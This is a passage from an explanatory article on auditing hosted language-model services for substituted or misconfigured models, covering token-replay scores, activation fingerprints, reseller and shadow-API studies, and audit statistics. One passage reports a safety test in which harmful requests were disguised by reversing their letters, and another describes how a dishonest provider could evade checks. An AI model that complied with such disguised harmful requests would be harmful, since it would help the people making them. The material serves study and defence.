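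Samplers that draw a single number between 0 and 1 need a different score, and Karvonen and colleagues propose one based on how far the draw lies from the returned token's range. Suppose that in the reference, one token has the range from 0 to 0.73 and another has the rest. A draw of 0.74 selects the second token, but if the provider returned the first, the draw was only 0.01 outside that token's range. If the draw was 0.95, it was 0.22 outside, and returning the first token is far more suspicious.

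### How many tokens a fault takes to find

To test the method, the team generated answers of up to 512 tokens to 2,000 chat prompts, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model ran in nine configurations. The reference configuration used vLLM on a single H200 GPU at 16 bits and a temperature of 1.0. Four others were honest variations in hardware or software, also used for calibration. The remaining four each had one deliberate fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit cache, a temperature of 1.1, or the wrong seed. The team then replayed every answer through the reference, about a million tokens per configuration.

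Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest. That holds for the two smaller models, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B the share fell to 97% on another GPU and 95% with other software. The team also ran copies with 8-bit weights:

| Provider's set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Honest, on an A100 GPU | 99% | 99% | 97% |
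| Honest, with Hugging Face software | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| 8-bit weights | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| 8-bit cache | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| 4-bit weights | 92% | 92% | 93% |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

A high match rate is weak evidence that an answer was produced as claimed. Even with the wrong seed, at least three quarters of the tokens matched, because one token often has nearly all the probability. A 4-bit copy of the model matched the original's tokens more than 90% of the time. An auditor therefore has to find the evidence in a small minority of tokens.

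To measure how many tokens a check needs, the team averaged the margins over batches of one to 10,000 tokens and trained a classifier to tell honest batches from faulty ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the classifier's AUC for detecting 4-bit weights passed 0.999 at 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs.

But AUC averages a test's performance over all possible thresholds, including some that would flag half of all honest hosts. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also calculated it using only thresholds with a false positive rate of up to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is still chance:

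| Tokens in the batch | 4-bit weights: full AUC | 4-bit weights: up to 1% false positives | 8-bit cache: full AUC | 8-bit cache: up to 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 | 0.832 | 0.537 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 | 0.922 | 0.587 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.718 |
| 3,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.930 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An auditor who may have to accuse a host by name should use the stricter columns. That means collecting 1,000 tokens rather than 300 to detect 4-bit weights, and closer to 10,000 to detect an 8-bit cache. Even 10,000 tokens is a small sample, equal to 20 answers of 500 tokens each. On the two smaller models, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect every fault.

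The team trained a separate classifier for each fault, but an auditor of a real service doesn't know which fault to look for. Karvonen and colleagues suggest running several scores side by side, which takes little compute once the logits are available. However, five scores with a 1% false positive rate each could together flag up to 5% of honest hosts, so the auditor should make each threshold stricter.

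Using more than one score helps catch rare faults. In one test, a simulated bug made the software ignore the logits for 1% of tokens and choose at random from the top two or the top 32. Token-DiFR caught both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average margin missed the two-token version because ordinary differences between GPUs hid it. Counting only the most extreme margins perfectly separated the buggy batches from the bug-free ones with 10,000 tokens.

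An average over a whole batch could also hide the fact that a provider sends some requests to another model. If the other model lowers the match rate by 20 percentage points but answers only one request in ten, the average falls by two points, about as much as it would with 8-bit weights. But if tokens match independently at a rate of 98%, the match rate of a 200-token answer from the promised model has a standard deviation of about one point, so a single answer at 78% would stand out clearly. Auditors should therefore check each answer's score as well as the average.

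### When the hardware differs

When the honest set-ups include different types of GPU, Token-DiFR's average margin misses a wrong temperature of 1.1 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens. This is because answers at that temperature matched the reference more often (99% of the time) than honest answers from an A100 did (97%). When the noise is fixed, making it 10% larger seldom changes which token is chosen. With matching hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the wrong temperature.

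A simpler score, cross-entropy, detected the wrong temperature even with mixed hardware. It is the average of −log *p* over the returned tokens, where *p* is the probability the reference assigns to each token. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, which raises the average. Cross-entropy also needs no seed, so an auditor can use it when the provider doesn't offer one.

Cross-entropy needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect faults such as quantization, and it is easier to cheat. Quantization makes answers slightly less likely under the original model, while a lower temperature makes them more likely. In a test where the temperature of a 4-bit Llama copy was lowered until the two effects cancelled out, cross-entropy did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected the copy, because changing the temperature also changes which tokens are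 chosen under the shared noise.

Auditors might not have to tolerate rounding differences if providers disclosed more. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software on rented GPUs and got bit-identical results whenever the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and the way work was divided between GPUs were the same. The exceptions were some models with integer-quantized weights, whose software added partial sums in whatever order they arrived. Most of these details stay fixed while a service runs. The batch size changes, but a provider could record it as one integer for each pass through the model.

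The auditor wouldn't necessarily need the same GPUs either. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs and predicts their results exactly. Most of its tests covered single blocks of a small model, Qwen3 4B, plus a full pass through that model, so it is some way from being a practical tool for checking a large commercial service. If it scales, the auditor could require an exact match instead of having to agree on a tolerance with the provider, and a provider that reported the wrong hardware or software would generally fail the check.

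### Replaying at temperature zero

Few auditors can get a shared seed from a commercial host today. At temperature zero they don't need one, because the noise drops out of the formula and the margin is the gap between two logits. Karvonen and colleagues note that an auditor can therefore check any host of an open-weight model without the host's cooperation. If hosts did offer shared seeds, an auditor could later check any logged request, at any temperature, as long as the log contained the seed and settings.

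A host could run the full model only for requests at temperature zero, so a pass is weaker evidence about ordinary traffic. Some hosts also ignore the temperature setting. *API-TAIL* surveyed services for two open-weight models on OpenRouter, and six of the 36 endpoints it classified showed no clear difference between answers at temperatures of 0 and 1. A host that samples at random despite a request for temperature zero will often return something other than the top-scoring token, even if it is running the right model. Before replaying answers, an auditor should send each of a few prompts several times and check that the answers to each mostly begin the same way.

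Software that forces answers into a fixed format can also cause false alarms. A reference without Moonshot's Enforcer, for example, might assign the highest probability to a token that the Enforcer blocks, and so count the permitted token as a mismatch. Testing with ordinary chat questions avoids this problem.

### Five hosts of Llama 3.1 8B

Karvonen and colleagues used the temperature-zero method for their audit of five public hosts in November 2025.

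The researchers first ran four copies of the model themselves, all in vLLM: one at 16 bits, one with 8-bit weights, one with an 8-bit cache and one with 4-bit weights. Each copy answered 2,000 prompts with up to 500 tokens per answer. They replayed the answers through the 16-bit copy and averaged the margins for each copy, which gave four points on a scale. They then sent the same prompts to the five hosts and scored about 500,000 tokens from each in the same way.

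| Host | Score | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Groq | Between the 16-bit copy and the one with an 8-bit cache | Fits the near-16-bit service it advertised |
| Silicon Flow | Close to the copy with 8-bit weights | Fits the 8-bit service it advertised |
| Cerebras | Higher than both | An older chat template and system prompt probably account for much of it |
| DeepInfra | Higher than both | Same as Cerebras |
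| Hyperbolic | Higher than both | None given |

The results for Groq and Silicon Flow are reassuring, but the other three are harder to judge. With half a million tokens from each host, chance can't plausibly explain a large gap, but the score doesn't identify the cause. Karvonen and colleagues say that a high score shows a different specification, which may or may not mean worse answers. If they had published only a ranking, readers could easily have mistaken it for a list of cheating hosts.

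The auditor could have settled more of this without sending another request, by rebuilding the 16-bit reference with the older template and system prompt and replaying the answers already collected. If Cerebras's score fell close to Groq's, the template would explain most of the gap. If it stayed high, the auditor would have good reason to suspect the weights, the precision or another setting. The auditor can replay the same saved answers against any number of possible specifications.

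Cross-entropy gave similar results in this audit. A host can't use the trick of adjusting the temperature when the temperature has to be zero. It could instead generate several candidate answers and return the least surprising one, but that would take extra time and computing power, which defeats the purpose of running a cheaper model. The scores are nearly a year old, and any of the five hosts may have changed its service since.

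### The token-difr package

The free token-difr package on PyPI does a smaller version of this audit without a GPU. It sends prompts to a chosen host through OpenRouter at temperature zero, converts the answers back into tokens, and checks them against a reference provider, normally Fireworks. The main result is the match rate, but the package also reports the average probability of the returned tokens and how far they fell below the reference's top-ranked token.

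The usual audit uses 100 prompts from a public collection of real conversations. With 200-token answers, it yields 20,000 tokens to compare, at a claimed cost of under two cents. The answer to a benchmark question can also run to thousands of tokens, but it gets only one mark, right or wrong. According to PyPI, benchmark scores usually vary by 5–10% between runs, while match rates vary by only about 0.1%.

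That claim is reasonable if the tokens are independent. With a true match rate of 98%, the standard error for 20,000 independent tokens is 0.1 percentage points. But tokens in the same answer share a prompt and a topic, so the uncertainty may be larger. If match rates varied between answers with a standard deviation of three points, the standard error for 100 answers would be 0.3 points. An auditor should calculate the standard error from the variation between answers, especially before drawing conclusions from a difference of half a point.

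A test of 100 prompts is too small to find rare faults reliably. If a fault affects 1% of requests, the test has a 37% chance of missing it.

The package works only at temperature zero. It can't prove that a host is secretly using 8-bit weights because, by PyPI's estimates, converting text back to tokens can lower the match rate as much as 8-bit precision does. It is useful for catching a wrong model or an altered system prompt, and for deciding which hosts to check with a full replay on the published weights.

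### Fingerprints from inside the model

Two copies of a model can compute different logits and still choose the same token, so comparing only the tokens can miss the difference. The model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to the logits, preserve such differences. A cooperating provider can save a compressed record of the activations, called an activation fingerprint, for the auditor to compare with a replay.

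Activation-DiFR, also from Karvonen and colleagues, makes the fingerprint by random projection. The provider and the auditor use a shared seed to generate the same set of random directions, and each records how far the activations extend along them:

fingerprint = P · a  distance = ‖P · a_provider − P · a_reference‖

Here *a* is the list of activations for one token and *P* is the table of random directions. Suppose the provider's activations are (3, 1, 0, 2) and the reference's are (3, 1, 1, 2). With the two directions (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the provider's fingerprint is (1.0, 2.0) and the reference's is (1.5, 2.5), so the distance between them is about 0.71. Modern models have at least 4,096 activations per token at that layer, and the team compressed them to between one and 64 numbers. Random projections roughly preserve relative distances, so a badly altered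 model's fingerprint is still further from the reference's than an unaltered model's is.

This takes far fewer tokens than replaying text. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999, and four separated them perfectly from honest copies, even under the stricter measure. Detecting the 8-bit cache took about 16 tokens, compared with thousands for Token-DiFR. An auditor can therefore check a single short answer, which is useful when a customer complains about one reply. A Token-DiFR result on 10,000 tokens describes the whole batch and may reveal little about any one answer in it.

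An older method, *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's final layer. In a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, who developed Activation-DiFR, their method needed less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. To detect an 8-bit cache on Llama 3.1 8B with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR used 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC used 0.63. When the provider and auditor had different GPUs, the figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B were 7.25 and 32 bytes. Even at 32 bytes per token, the fingerprint for a 500-token answer is only 16 kilobytes.

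The larger obstacle is that the provider has to modify its serving software to save the fingerprints and send them with its answers, and no outside auditor can force it to do this.

Fingerprints also can't show that the text was honestly sampled, only that the advertised model processed it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run the advertised model over the finished text, and send the resulting fingerprint. At false positive rates of up to 1%, Activation-DiFR also did no better than chance at detecting a wrong seed or temperature.

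Karvonen and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is pointless, because the provider would still have to run the expensive model it advertised. That is right about memory, but probably too optimistic about computing time. By their figures, a model processes finished text three to five times as fast as it writes. If the cheap model needs a sixth of the advertised model's computing time, a provider with enough memory for both could write with the cheap model, fingerprint with the advertised one, and use only 37% to 50% of the computing time of an honest answer.

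Checking the sampling as well closes most of this gap. If the provider also shares its seed, text from the cheap model will show large margins under Token-DiFR. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) combines checks in this way for a language model trained with the help of computers that its developers did not control. Each contributor generates text and sends TOPLOC fingerprints, and validators check the computation and the sampling separately. Validation is up to 100 times as fast as generation. Validators can save more time by checking only a random selection of batches, since contributors don't know which batches will be checked and lose their reward if one fails. If validators check 5% of batches, a contributor who cheats on 40 has an 87% chance of having at least one of those checked.

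## Running an audit and reporting what it found

After choosing a test and a reference, an auditor still has many smaller decisions to make, such as how many answers to collect and whether to count a refusal as a wrong answer. Any of these can change a borderline provider's result from a pass to a fail. An auditor who makes these decisions after seeing the results can easily, without meaning to, make the choices that lead to an accusation.

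### Fixing the rule beforehand

The audit should start with a dated document that states the specification, the prompts, the number of answers, the threshold, and the treatment of refusals and failed requests. Wu, Zhao and colleagues did much of this for their October 2026 study of 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, fixing the questions and scoring rules before they collected any reseller's answers. For each model, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and they asked each question five times. They flagged a reseller if the difference between its accuracy and the official API's was statistically significant, or if it was nearly significant and at least 20 percentage points.

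Such choices affected the team's results. One reseller's Opus 5 answered 88.0% of the questions correctly, against 96.8% for the official API. That gap was large enough for a flag if refusals counted as wrong answers, but not if the team left them out. The comparison between cheap and expensive resellers also depended on the method. At first, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was 7%, above the usual 5% limit. The team then added a stricter way of counting flags, and the figure fell to 2%. Publishing only the 2% would have misled readers, even though the figure was accurate. The team published both numbers and warned that the 2% was not stronger evidence.

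### Choosing the prompts

Audit prompts should come from real use. A customer can take them from its own logs after removing private details, and a public auditor can use a published collection of real conversations. The sample should keep the usual mix of lengths, languages and tools, since a fault may affect only one kind of request.

Whether an auditor detects a substituted model can depend on the kind of question asked. Zhang and colleagues found a service whose "GPT-4o-mini" answered like Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and they ran both genuine models on two benchmarks. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen scored 42.9% and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6%, so an auditor who asked only those questions would have seen almost no difference. On competition mathematics, Qwen scored 3.3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4%.

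An auditor can check for such blind spots in advance by mixing answers from the promised model with answers from a likely substitute. When Wu, Zhao and colleagues did this, their test always caught a simulated reseller that sent a quarter of its requests to Claude Haiku 4.5. But when GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra on a quarter of requests, the test caught the switch only 4% of the time, and when Luna replaced Astra on half of them, 78% of the time. Luna's knowledge is more recent than Astra's, so questions about the news could not separate them. These figures are probably optimistic, because the team had used the same substitutes' answers to select the questions.

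### How many answers are enough

Suppose a share *p* of a service's answers is faulty and the auditor recognises a share *s* of the faults. The chance of catching at least one in *n* independent answers is

1 − (1 − p · s)^n

If 10% of answers are faulty and every fault is recognisable, an auditor who checks 50 answers has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one fault. If the auditor recognises only one fault in five, that chance falls to 64%. The second case is more realistic for many faults, because although anyone can spot Thai characters in an English reply, a slightly weaker argument looks like an ordinary answer.

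When the auditor finds no faults, the same reasoning gives a limit on how common they could be. The 95% upper bound is the fault rate *p* at which *n* answers would all be clean 5% of the time. It solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/n. Fifty clean answers are compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6%, and 300 with a rate of up to about 1%. A customer who wants 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is faulty needs an audit of about 3,000 answers that finds no faults.

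Wu, Zhao and colleagues applied this reasoning when they searched 1,686 answers to programming requests for malicious additions, such as dangerous commands or fake software packages. They found none, which gives an upper bound of 0.18% on their rate. A second round raised the total to 3,332 answers and lowered the bound to 0.09%. But the bound covers only additions the team could recognise in answers to short, harmless requests, so a reseller that tampered only with long sessions involving passwords and tools would have passed.

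Testing more often produces more false alarms. An auditor who tests twenty honest providers every week at a 1% false positive rate would run 1,040 tests a year and raise about ten false alarms. Each provider would have a 41% chance of at least one during the year. Requiring a second failed test before publishing would cut false alarms caused by chance to about one a decade. It would not help a provider whose harmless system prompt triggered the first alarm, because the prompt would trigger the second one too.

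Auditors can also require stronger evidence as they make more comparisons. Wu, Zhao and colleagues used a statistical correction that does this, and the result depends on which comparisons they count together. One reseller's Astra scored 93.6%, against an official 99.2%. The difference was significant when the team corrected for the few resellers tested in the same batch, but not when they corrected for all 35 combinations of reseller and model that they later retested. They had planned a single correction for the first round but applied a separate one to each batch.

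### Why 20,000 tokens are not 20,000 pieces of evidence

These formulas assume independent observations, but tokens in the same answer share a server, settings, a prompt and a topic. If a badly configured server handles a request, the fault may affect every token in the answer.

If an auditor checks 100 answers of 200 tokens each and finds no sign of misrouting, the upper bound on the share of misrouted requests is 3/100, or 3%. Using the token count instead would give 3/20,000, or 0.015%, and make the audit look 200 times as thorough as it was.

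Averages such as the match rate have the same problem in a milder form. A common approximation for the number of independent observations is

effective sample = N / [1 + (m − 1) · ρ]

where *N* is the total number of tokens, *m* is the number per answer, and ρ is the correlation between tokens in the same answer. With 20,000 tokens, 200 per answer and a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample is about 1,800, and the margin of error is more than three times as wide as the raw count suggests.

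Repeated answers to one question overlap in the same way. In the reseller study, one service's accuracy on Opus 5 was 28.8 points below the official API's. If all 125 answers on each side were independent, the 95% interval for that gap would run from about 21 to 37 points. Wu, Zhao and colleagues resampled whole questions, keeping the repeats together, and got an interval from 12.8 to 46.4 points. The gap is still clearly real, but the 125 answers gave only about as much information as 30 independent ones. The team would have learned more by asking more questions and repeating each one fewer times.

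### Looking at results before the end

An auditor who watches the answers arrive will be tempted to stop as soon as the difference looks significant. Each check gives a chance difference another opportunity to look significant, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest services at a fixed sample size will flag more than 5% if the auditor repeats it as answers come in.

*SLICE* (Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron, 2026) tested the effect of constant monitoring using real replies from two Qwen models. The paper built streams of 300 replies in which the smaller model answered 10% of the time, and recalculated a fixed-sample interval for that share as the replies arrived. The interval should have missed the true share in no more than 10% of streams, but constant monitoring made it miss more often.

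Their alternative tests each possible substitution share separately. Every candidate share has a running score that starts at 1. For each new reply, the auditor also simulates *K* replies from a service with that share, then multiplies the running score by

(K + 1) · T(real reply) / [T(real reply) + sum of T over the simulated replies]

Here *T* is a positive number that measures how much a reply looks like it came from some other share. If the real reply scores 4 and three simulated ones score 1, 1 and 2, the factor is 4 × 4/8 = 2, and the running score doubles. If the candidate share is correct, the real reply is another draw from the same source and the factor averages 1. The running score, which starts at 1, then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game and has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The auditor rules out a candidate when its score reaches 10, and can stop at any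 time without raising the error rate. Once the score for 0% reaches 10, the auditor has evidence of substitution.

The method needs sample answers from both the promised model and the suspected substitute, so it suits an auditor who already knows which cheaper model to look for. Other auditors will find it easier to choose the sample size beforehand and wait until they have collected all the answers. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* proposes choosing the sample size separately for each endpoint, after estimating how much information that endpoint's answers provide.

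### Testing at several times, with a control

A service that is busy at noon may behave differently at night, so an audit should cover several times of day and more than one week. Lin and colleagues waited at least two hours before repeating a question, mainly to avoid getting a stored answer. Longer gaps between rounds also matter. One reseller in the October study slightly outscored the official Astra in the first round but was 24.8 points behind by 20 October. It sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not been awarded yet, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The reseller may have begun sending some requests to an older model. An audit that ended after the first round would have missed the drop in its score.

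In each session, the auditor should send the same prompts through the same software to a service known to be honest, usually the official API. If this control fails, the fault is probably in the test. The control also shows what score to expect from an honest service. In Lin and colleagues' study of ten resellers, which they call gateways, the classifier recognised 98% of the official API's GPT-4o answers. For the resellers, the share ranged from 47% to 95%. The reseller at 95% was only three points below the official API, a gap that could easily be chance, while the one at 47% was far below it.

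Running the same checks on the official API as a control can also expose a bad rule. Zhang and colleagues recommend a four-stage check for unofficial services: at least 24 fingerprint questions, Gao and colleagues' string test, three benchmark sessions, and a look at who runs the company. They recommend failing a service that is flagged at any stage. The benchmark stage flags a service if, among other things, the standard deviation of its response time exceeds 15% of the mean. But Lin and colleagues measured 35% to 67% for GPT-4o on the official API, depending on the type of question, so OpenAI's own service would probably have failed.

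Ideally the auditor also tests services known to be dishonest. Zhang and colleagues set up three honest endpoints and three that secretly ran another model. Their fingerprint test wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed substitutions 5% of the time. For the string test, the rates were 4.7% for false flags and 18.7% for missed substitutions. If the two tests' errors are independent, failing any service flagged by either test would catch more substitutions, but would wrongly flag about 7.5% of honest services.

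### Ruling out harmless causes

Before accusing a provider, the auditor should read the answers behind the score. In the second round of the October study, one reseller's Opus 5 looked much less accurate than the official model because it refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, while the official API refused one. Without the refusals, the difference disappeared. Another reseller's answers mentioned disabled tools, and it reported about 59,500 extra input tokens per request. Both would make sense if the reseller added a programming assistant's long instructions to every request.

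The auditor's own software can also raise false alarms. Wu, Zhao and colleagues' automatic scan for malicious content flagged 64 answers in the first round, and the team read them and judged them all harmless. Sixteen had come from the official APIs. In some cases the scanner had mistaken the character that continues a command on the next line for the name of a software package.

Some findings need much less interpretation. The same team told the services not to use tools, but four resellers returned tool calls anyway, 30 in all, 24 of them from one service. The official APIs returned none, and no service returned any in the second round. The replies clearly broke an explicit instruction, which can be seen without a statistical test, but they don't show whether the reseller or a company further upstream was responsible.

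Bills are also easier to check than models. Lin and colleagues multiplied each reseller's reported token counts by its published prices for GPT-4o and compared the results with the bills. Eight of the ten bills matched, one was 7.6% too high, and one was 62.8% too high ($11.09 instead of $6.81). This check assumes the reported token counts are accurate. The reseller in the October study whose customers paid for surplus tokens reported 4,418 input tokens for one question, while the official API reported 36. Most of the 4,418 were cached tokens, which services bill at a discount because they have processed the same text before, but cached tokens still made up 29% of that reseller's charges for Astra in the second round.

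### What the shadow API study found

The study by Zhang and colleagues covers the whole process, from finding services to wording an accusation. To find shadow APIs that researchers had used, the team started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 used language model APIs, and 21 of the 92 called a shadow API. The team searched GitHub for other projects that used the same addresses, found more addresses in those projects, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. This gave them their 17 services and 187 papers.

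They then tested three of the services between September and December 2025, choosing popular ones that offered all the models they needed. They tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint check, meaning their answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three deviated, meaning their answers matched the right model but were unusually far from its normal answers.

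The largest fall in accuracy was on medical exam questions, where Gemini-2.5-flash dropped from 84% to about 37% on three endpoints that the fingerprint check had identified as the right model. On a legal test, the same endpoints' accuracy fell by 40 to 43 points. The team suspects that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. The three services also agreed with Google's answers at nearly identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65%. A shared supplier would explain that, but the team could not establish the cause.

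To test safety, the team sent harmful requests in disguised forms and had another model rate the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. When they reversed the letters of the requests, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. GPT-5-mini's scores rose at one service, from 0.02 to 0.04 on one set of requests and from 0.01 to 0.05 on another. Although these scores at least doubled, they stayed close to zero, so the fall for Gemini is much stronger evidence of a real difference.

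The 45.83% figure describes only three services, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly do not extend it to the other 14. In four of the eleven mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A seller has little to gain from that kind of swap, so it may reflect careless routing or confusion between similar models.

The most striking result, that two services' GPT-5 endpoints matched the small open-weight model GLM-4-9B, is doubtful. The endpoints' accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 points below the official API's, and a model that small would be expected to do far worse. The match was also poor, with answers 20.9 and 23.5 units from the GLM profile, while genuine GPT-5 answers were 13.1 units from the GPT-5 profile. A fingerprint test picks the nearest model in its collection, even if the real one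 is missing. These results are good evidence that the endpoints differed from the official GPT-5, but weak evidence that they ran GLM.

### Wording a finding

Zhang and colleagues separate three claims that an auditor might make, and their distinction is a good basis for writing up any audit:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How an auditor could put it |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | The service differs from the reference on something measured | "The endpoint answered 37% of the questions correctly, and the official API answered 84%." |
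| Evidence of substitution | The answers match a specific other model | "The endpoint's answers were closer to model B than to model A. This supports substitution but does not prove it." |
| Deceptive claim | A company sells the endpoint as one model while its answers match another | "The company sells this endpoint as model A, but its answers matched model B. The test does not show why." |

Most audits can support only the first claim. This is true of the audit of five Llama hosts, where an old chat template probably explained much of the difference at two of them. The Gemini result also supports only the first claim, however large the fall in accuracy.

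The third claim's name is unfortunate because most readers will take "deceptive" as an accusation of lying, although Zhang and colleagues state that it describes the mismatch and not the operator's intent. The evidence for the claim is the same fingerprint match as for substitution, plus the fact that somebody charges for the endpoint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* lists misconfiguration and cost control alongside misrepresentation as reasons why another model might answer. It is safer to state the advertised name and the test result, as in the table, and omit "deceptive".

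Wu, Zhao and colleagues' label "confirmed behavioral inconsistency" has a similar problem. It means only that a significant gap was larger than 20 points, but a reader could easily take "confirmed" to mean somebody had verified a substitution.

A pass needs equally careful wording. An auditor who reports finding no difference should also report the size of difference the test could have found. For the reseller study, the report should also say that the test usually missed Luna when Luna answered a quarter of Astra's requests.

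### The provider's reply and the published record

Zhang and colleagues kept their audit secret from the shadow services but notified the official developers and began notifying the papers' authors. They presented these messages as alerts about where the answers came from, not as accusations of misconduct. Secrecy makes sense during the test, but a provider can no longer change the answers once an auditor has saved them.

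Before publishing, the auditor should send the provider the prompts, answers, times and request numbers, and allow perhaps two weeks for a reply. If the provider blames an old template or a disclosed fallback, the auditor can test that explanation on the saved answers. If the provider has fixed a real fault in the meantime, the published result should include both the original finding and the repair. Customers who used the service before the repair may need that record to claim a refund.

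The published data should let someone else repeat the calculation. Wu, Zhao and colleagues released anonymous counts of correct answers and a script, so outsiders can check how the choice of correction changed the flags. They withheld the full question set and the answers, so nobody else can check the scoring. Publishing everything would make the questions useless for the next audit, since providers could prepare for them. A reasonable compromise is to write more questions than one audit needs, publish the used ones with their answers, and save the rest. The auditor should also publish the results for every provider tested, including those that passed, because chance alone would produce about one failure in 20 tests at a 5% false positive rate.

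## Providers that may recognise the test, and what their cooperation adds

Auditors keep some of their questions unpublished because a provider could prepare for the ones it has seen. A provider that can tell tests from ordinary traffic can also pass every test while serving its customers something worse.

Sending more test requests doesn't solve this. Suppose a host answers every test request with the promised model but sends 30% of ordinary requests to a cheaper one. A hundred test answers with no substitutions would put the estimated share of substituted answers below about 3%, and a thousand would put it below 0.3%. Both estimates apply only to test requests, so the larger test gives a more precise figure that is still wrong for ordinary requests.

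Cai and colleagues define honesty relative to the prompts that a particular user sends. A pass on other prompts is evidence for that user only if the provider treats both kinds alike. A fixed public question set cannot establish this, because the provider can read the set and recognise its questions. Public sets are still useful for finding accidental faults that nobody is trying to hide, such as the one in Microsoft's Azure deployment, which was exposed by a mathematics exam that anyone could download.

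Similarly, a pass at temperature zero applies only to customers who use that setting, even when the provider is honest. A host that mistakenly ran all its other requests at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 would still pass perfectly, and so would one with the wrong filters on unlikely tokens.

### Natural prompts and fresh questions

Prompts taken from real work make a test harder to recognise and its results more relevant to customers. But an auditor can't confirm that the provider failed to notice the test, because a clean result looks the same if the provider noticed it and behaved well.

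Fresh questions prevent a provider from preparing answers in advance. They take more work, since the auditor needs new reference answers for every round, and they make rounds harder to compare. If a provider scores 95% in March and 91% in April, the April questions may simply have been harder, so the auditor should track the gap between the provider's score and the reference's score on the same questions.

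Both measures are worth taking, and they are probably enough for the accidental faults that seem to cause most trouble at established hosts. If a provider is looking for tests, the measures only make it less likely to recognise one, by an unknown amount.

### Auditing traffic that has already been served

A customer's own past traffic is much better evidence than test requests the provider may recognise. The provider answered those past requests before anyone had chosen them for examination, so it could have given them special treatment only by treating all of that customer's requests well. The results cover only customers who contribute their records, but they describe the service those customers actually received.

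A log usually holds one answer per prompt, which is enough for the rank-based test but not for the string test of Gao and colleagues in its usual form. An auditor with the model's weights can also replay logged answers token by token. If the log has no sampling seed, the auditor has to use cross-entropy, which needs samples five to ten times larger. A fault that takes 10,000 tokens to detect with a seed would then take 100 to 200 answers of 500 tokens each, which a busy customer may receive in an hour.

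*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) presents a protocol for later rerunning and checking workflows that chain model calls, searches and other tools. For each step, it keeps the input, the output, the context (such as the seed, the model version and any tool's reply) and the rule for judging a match. If any of these is missing, the check can't run, and nobody can tell whether the party holding the records refused to supply them or had a network fault.

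For a hosted language model, a customer should keep:

- the exact text sent, including the system prompt, tool definitions and anything the customer's own software added
- the full answer, as tokens if the service returns them
- the model name requested, the name and version in the reply, the endpoint, the time and the request number
- the temperature and other settings, with the documented defaults for any left unset
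- the sampling seed, if the provider offers one

The first item is easy to get wrong. In an early experiment, Alimoğlu sent the same question to a Claude model twice through a command-line tool. The answers scored 0.95 apart on a measure of difference in meaning, above the 0.608 he later set as the limit for a match. The tool had been picking up settings from the computer it ran on, so the difference came from his machine rather than the model. He discarded the answers and fixed the prompt.

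His main result is a reason not to judge old answers by their general meaning. With the 0.608 limit, the check accepted 44 of 45 honest reruns and rejected 104 of 105 answers to a different question. But it also accepted fabricated answers to the same question in 27 of 29 trials, even though each check took the median of five reruns. More reruns would not have helped, because they would only give a more precise measurement of a distance already below the limit. A separate limit for each request caught 19 of the 29. These are small numbers from one synthetic workflow, but a cheaper model's answer will usually be on the right topic too, so a check of meaning alone would often miss a substitution.

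The reference must also match the service as it was at the time. Published weights don't change, so an auditor can rerun an open-weight model years later. The developer of a closed model may have since withdrawn or altered the version that produced the original answers. A comparison with today's API would then show only that something has changed.

A log is also weaker evidence for anyone other than the customer who kept it, because the provider can claim that the customer edited it. The customer can partly guard against this by depositing a hash of each record with a third party the same day. A hash is a short code that changes if the record does, so it proves that nobody altered the record afterwards. But only the provider's signature on the answer would prove that the provider sent it.

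### What the records cost in privacy

The logs worth auditing contain whatever people typed, including medical questions, unreleased code and complaints about named colleagues. A customer that replays the logs on its own machines discloses nothing new, but an outside auditor would see the text, and using a hosted reference model would send it to another AI company.

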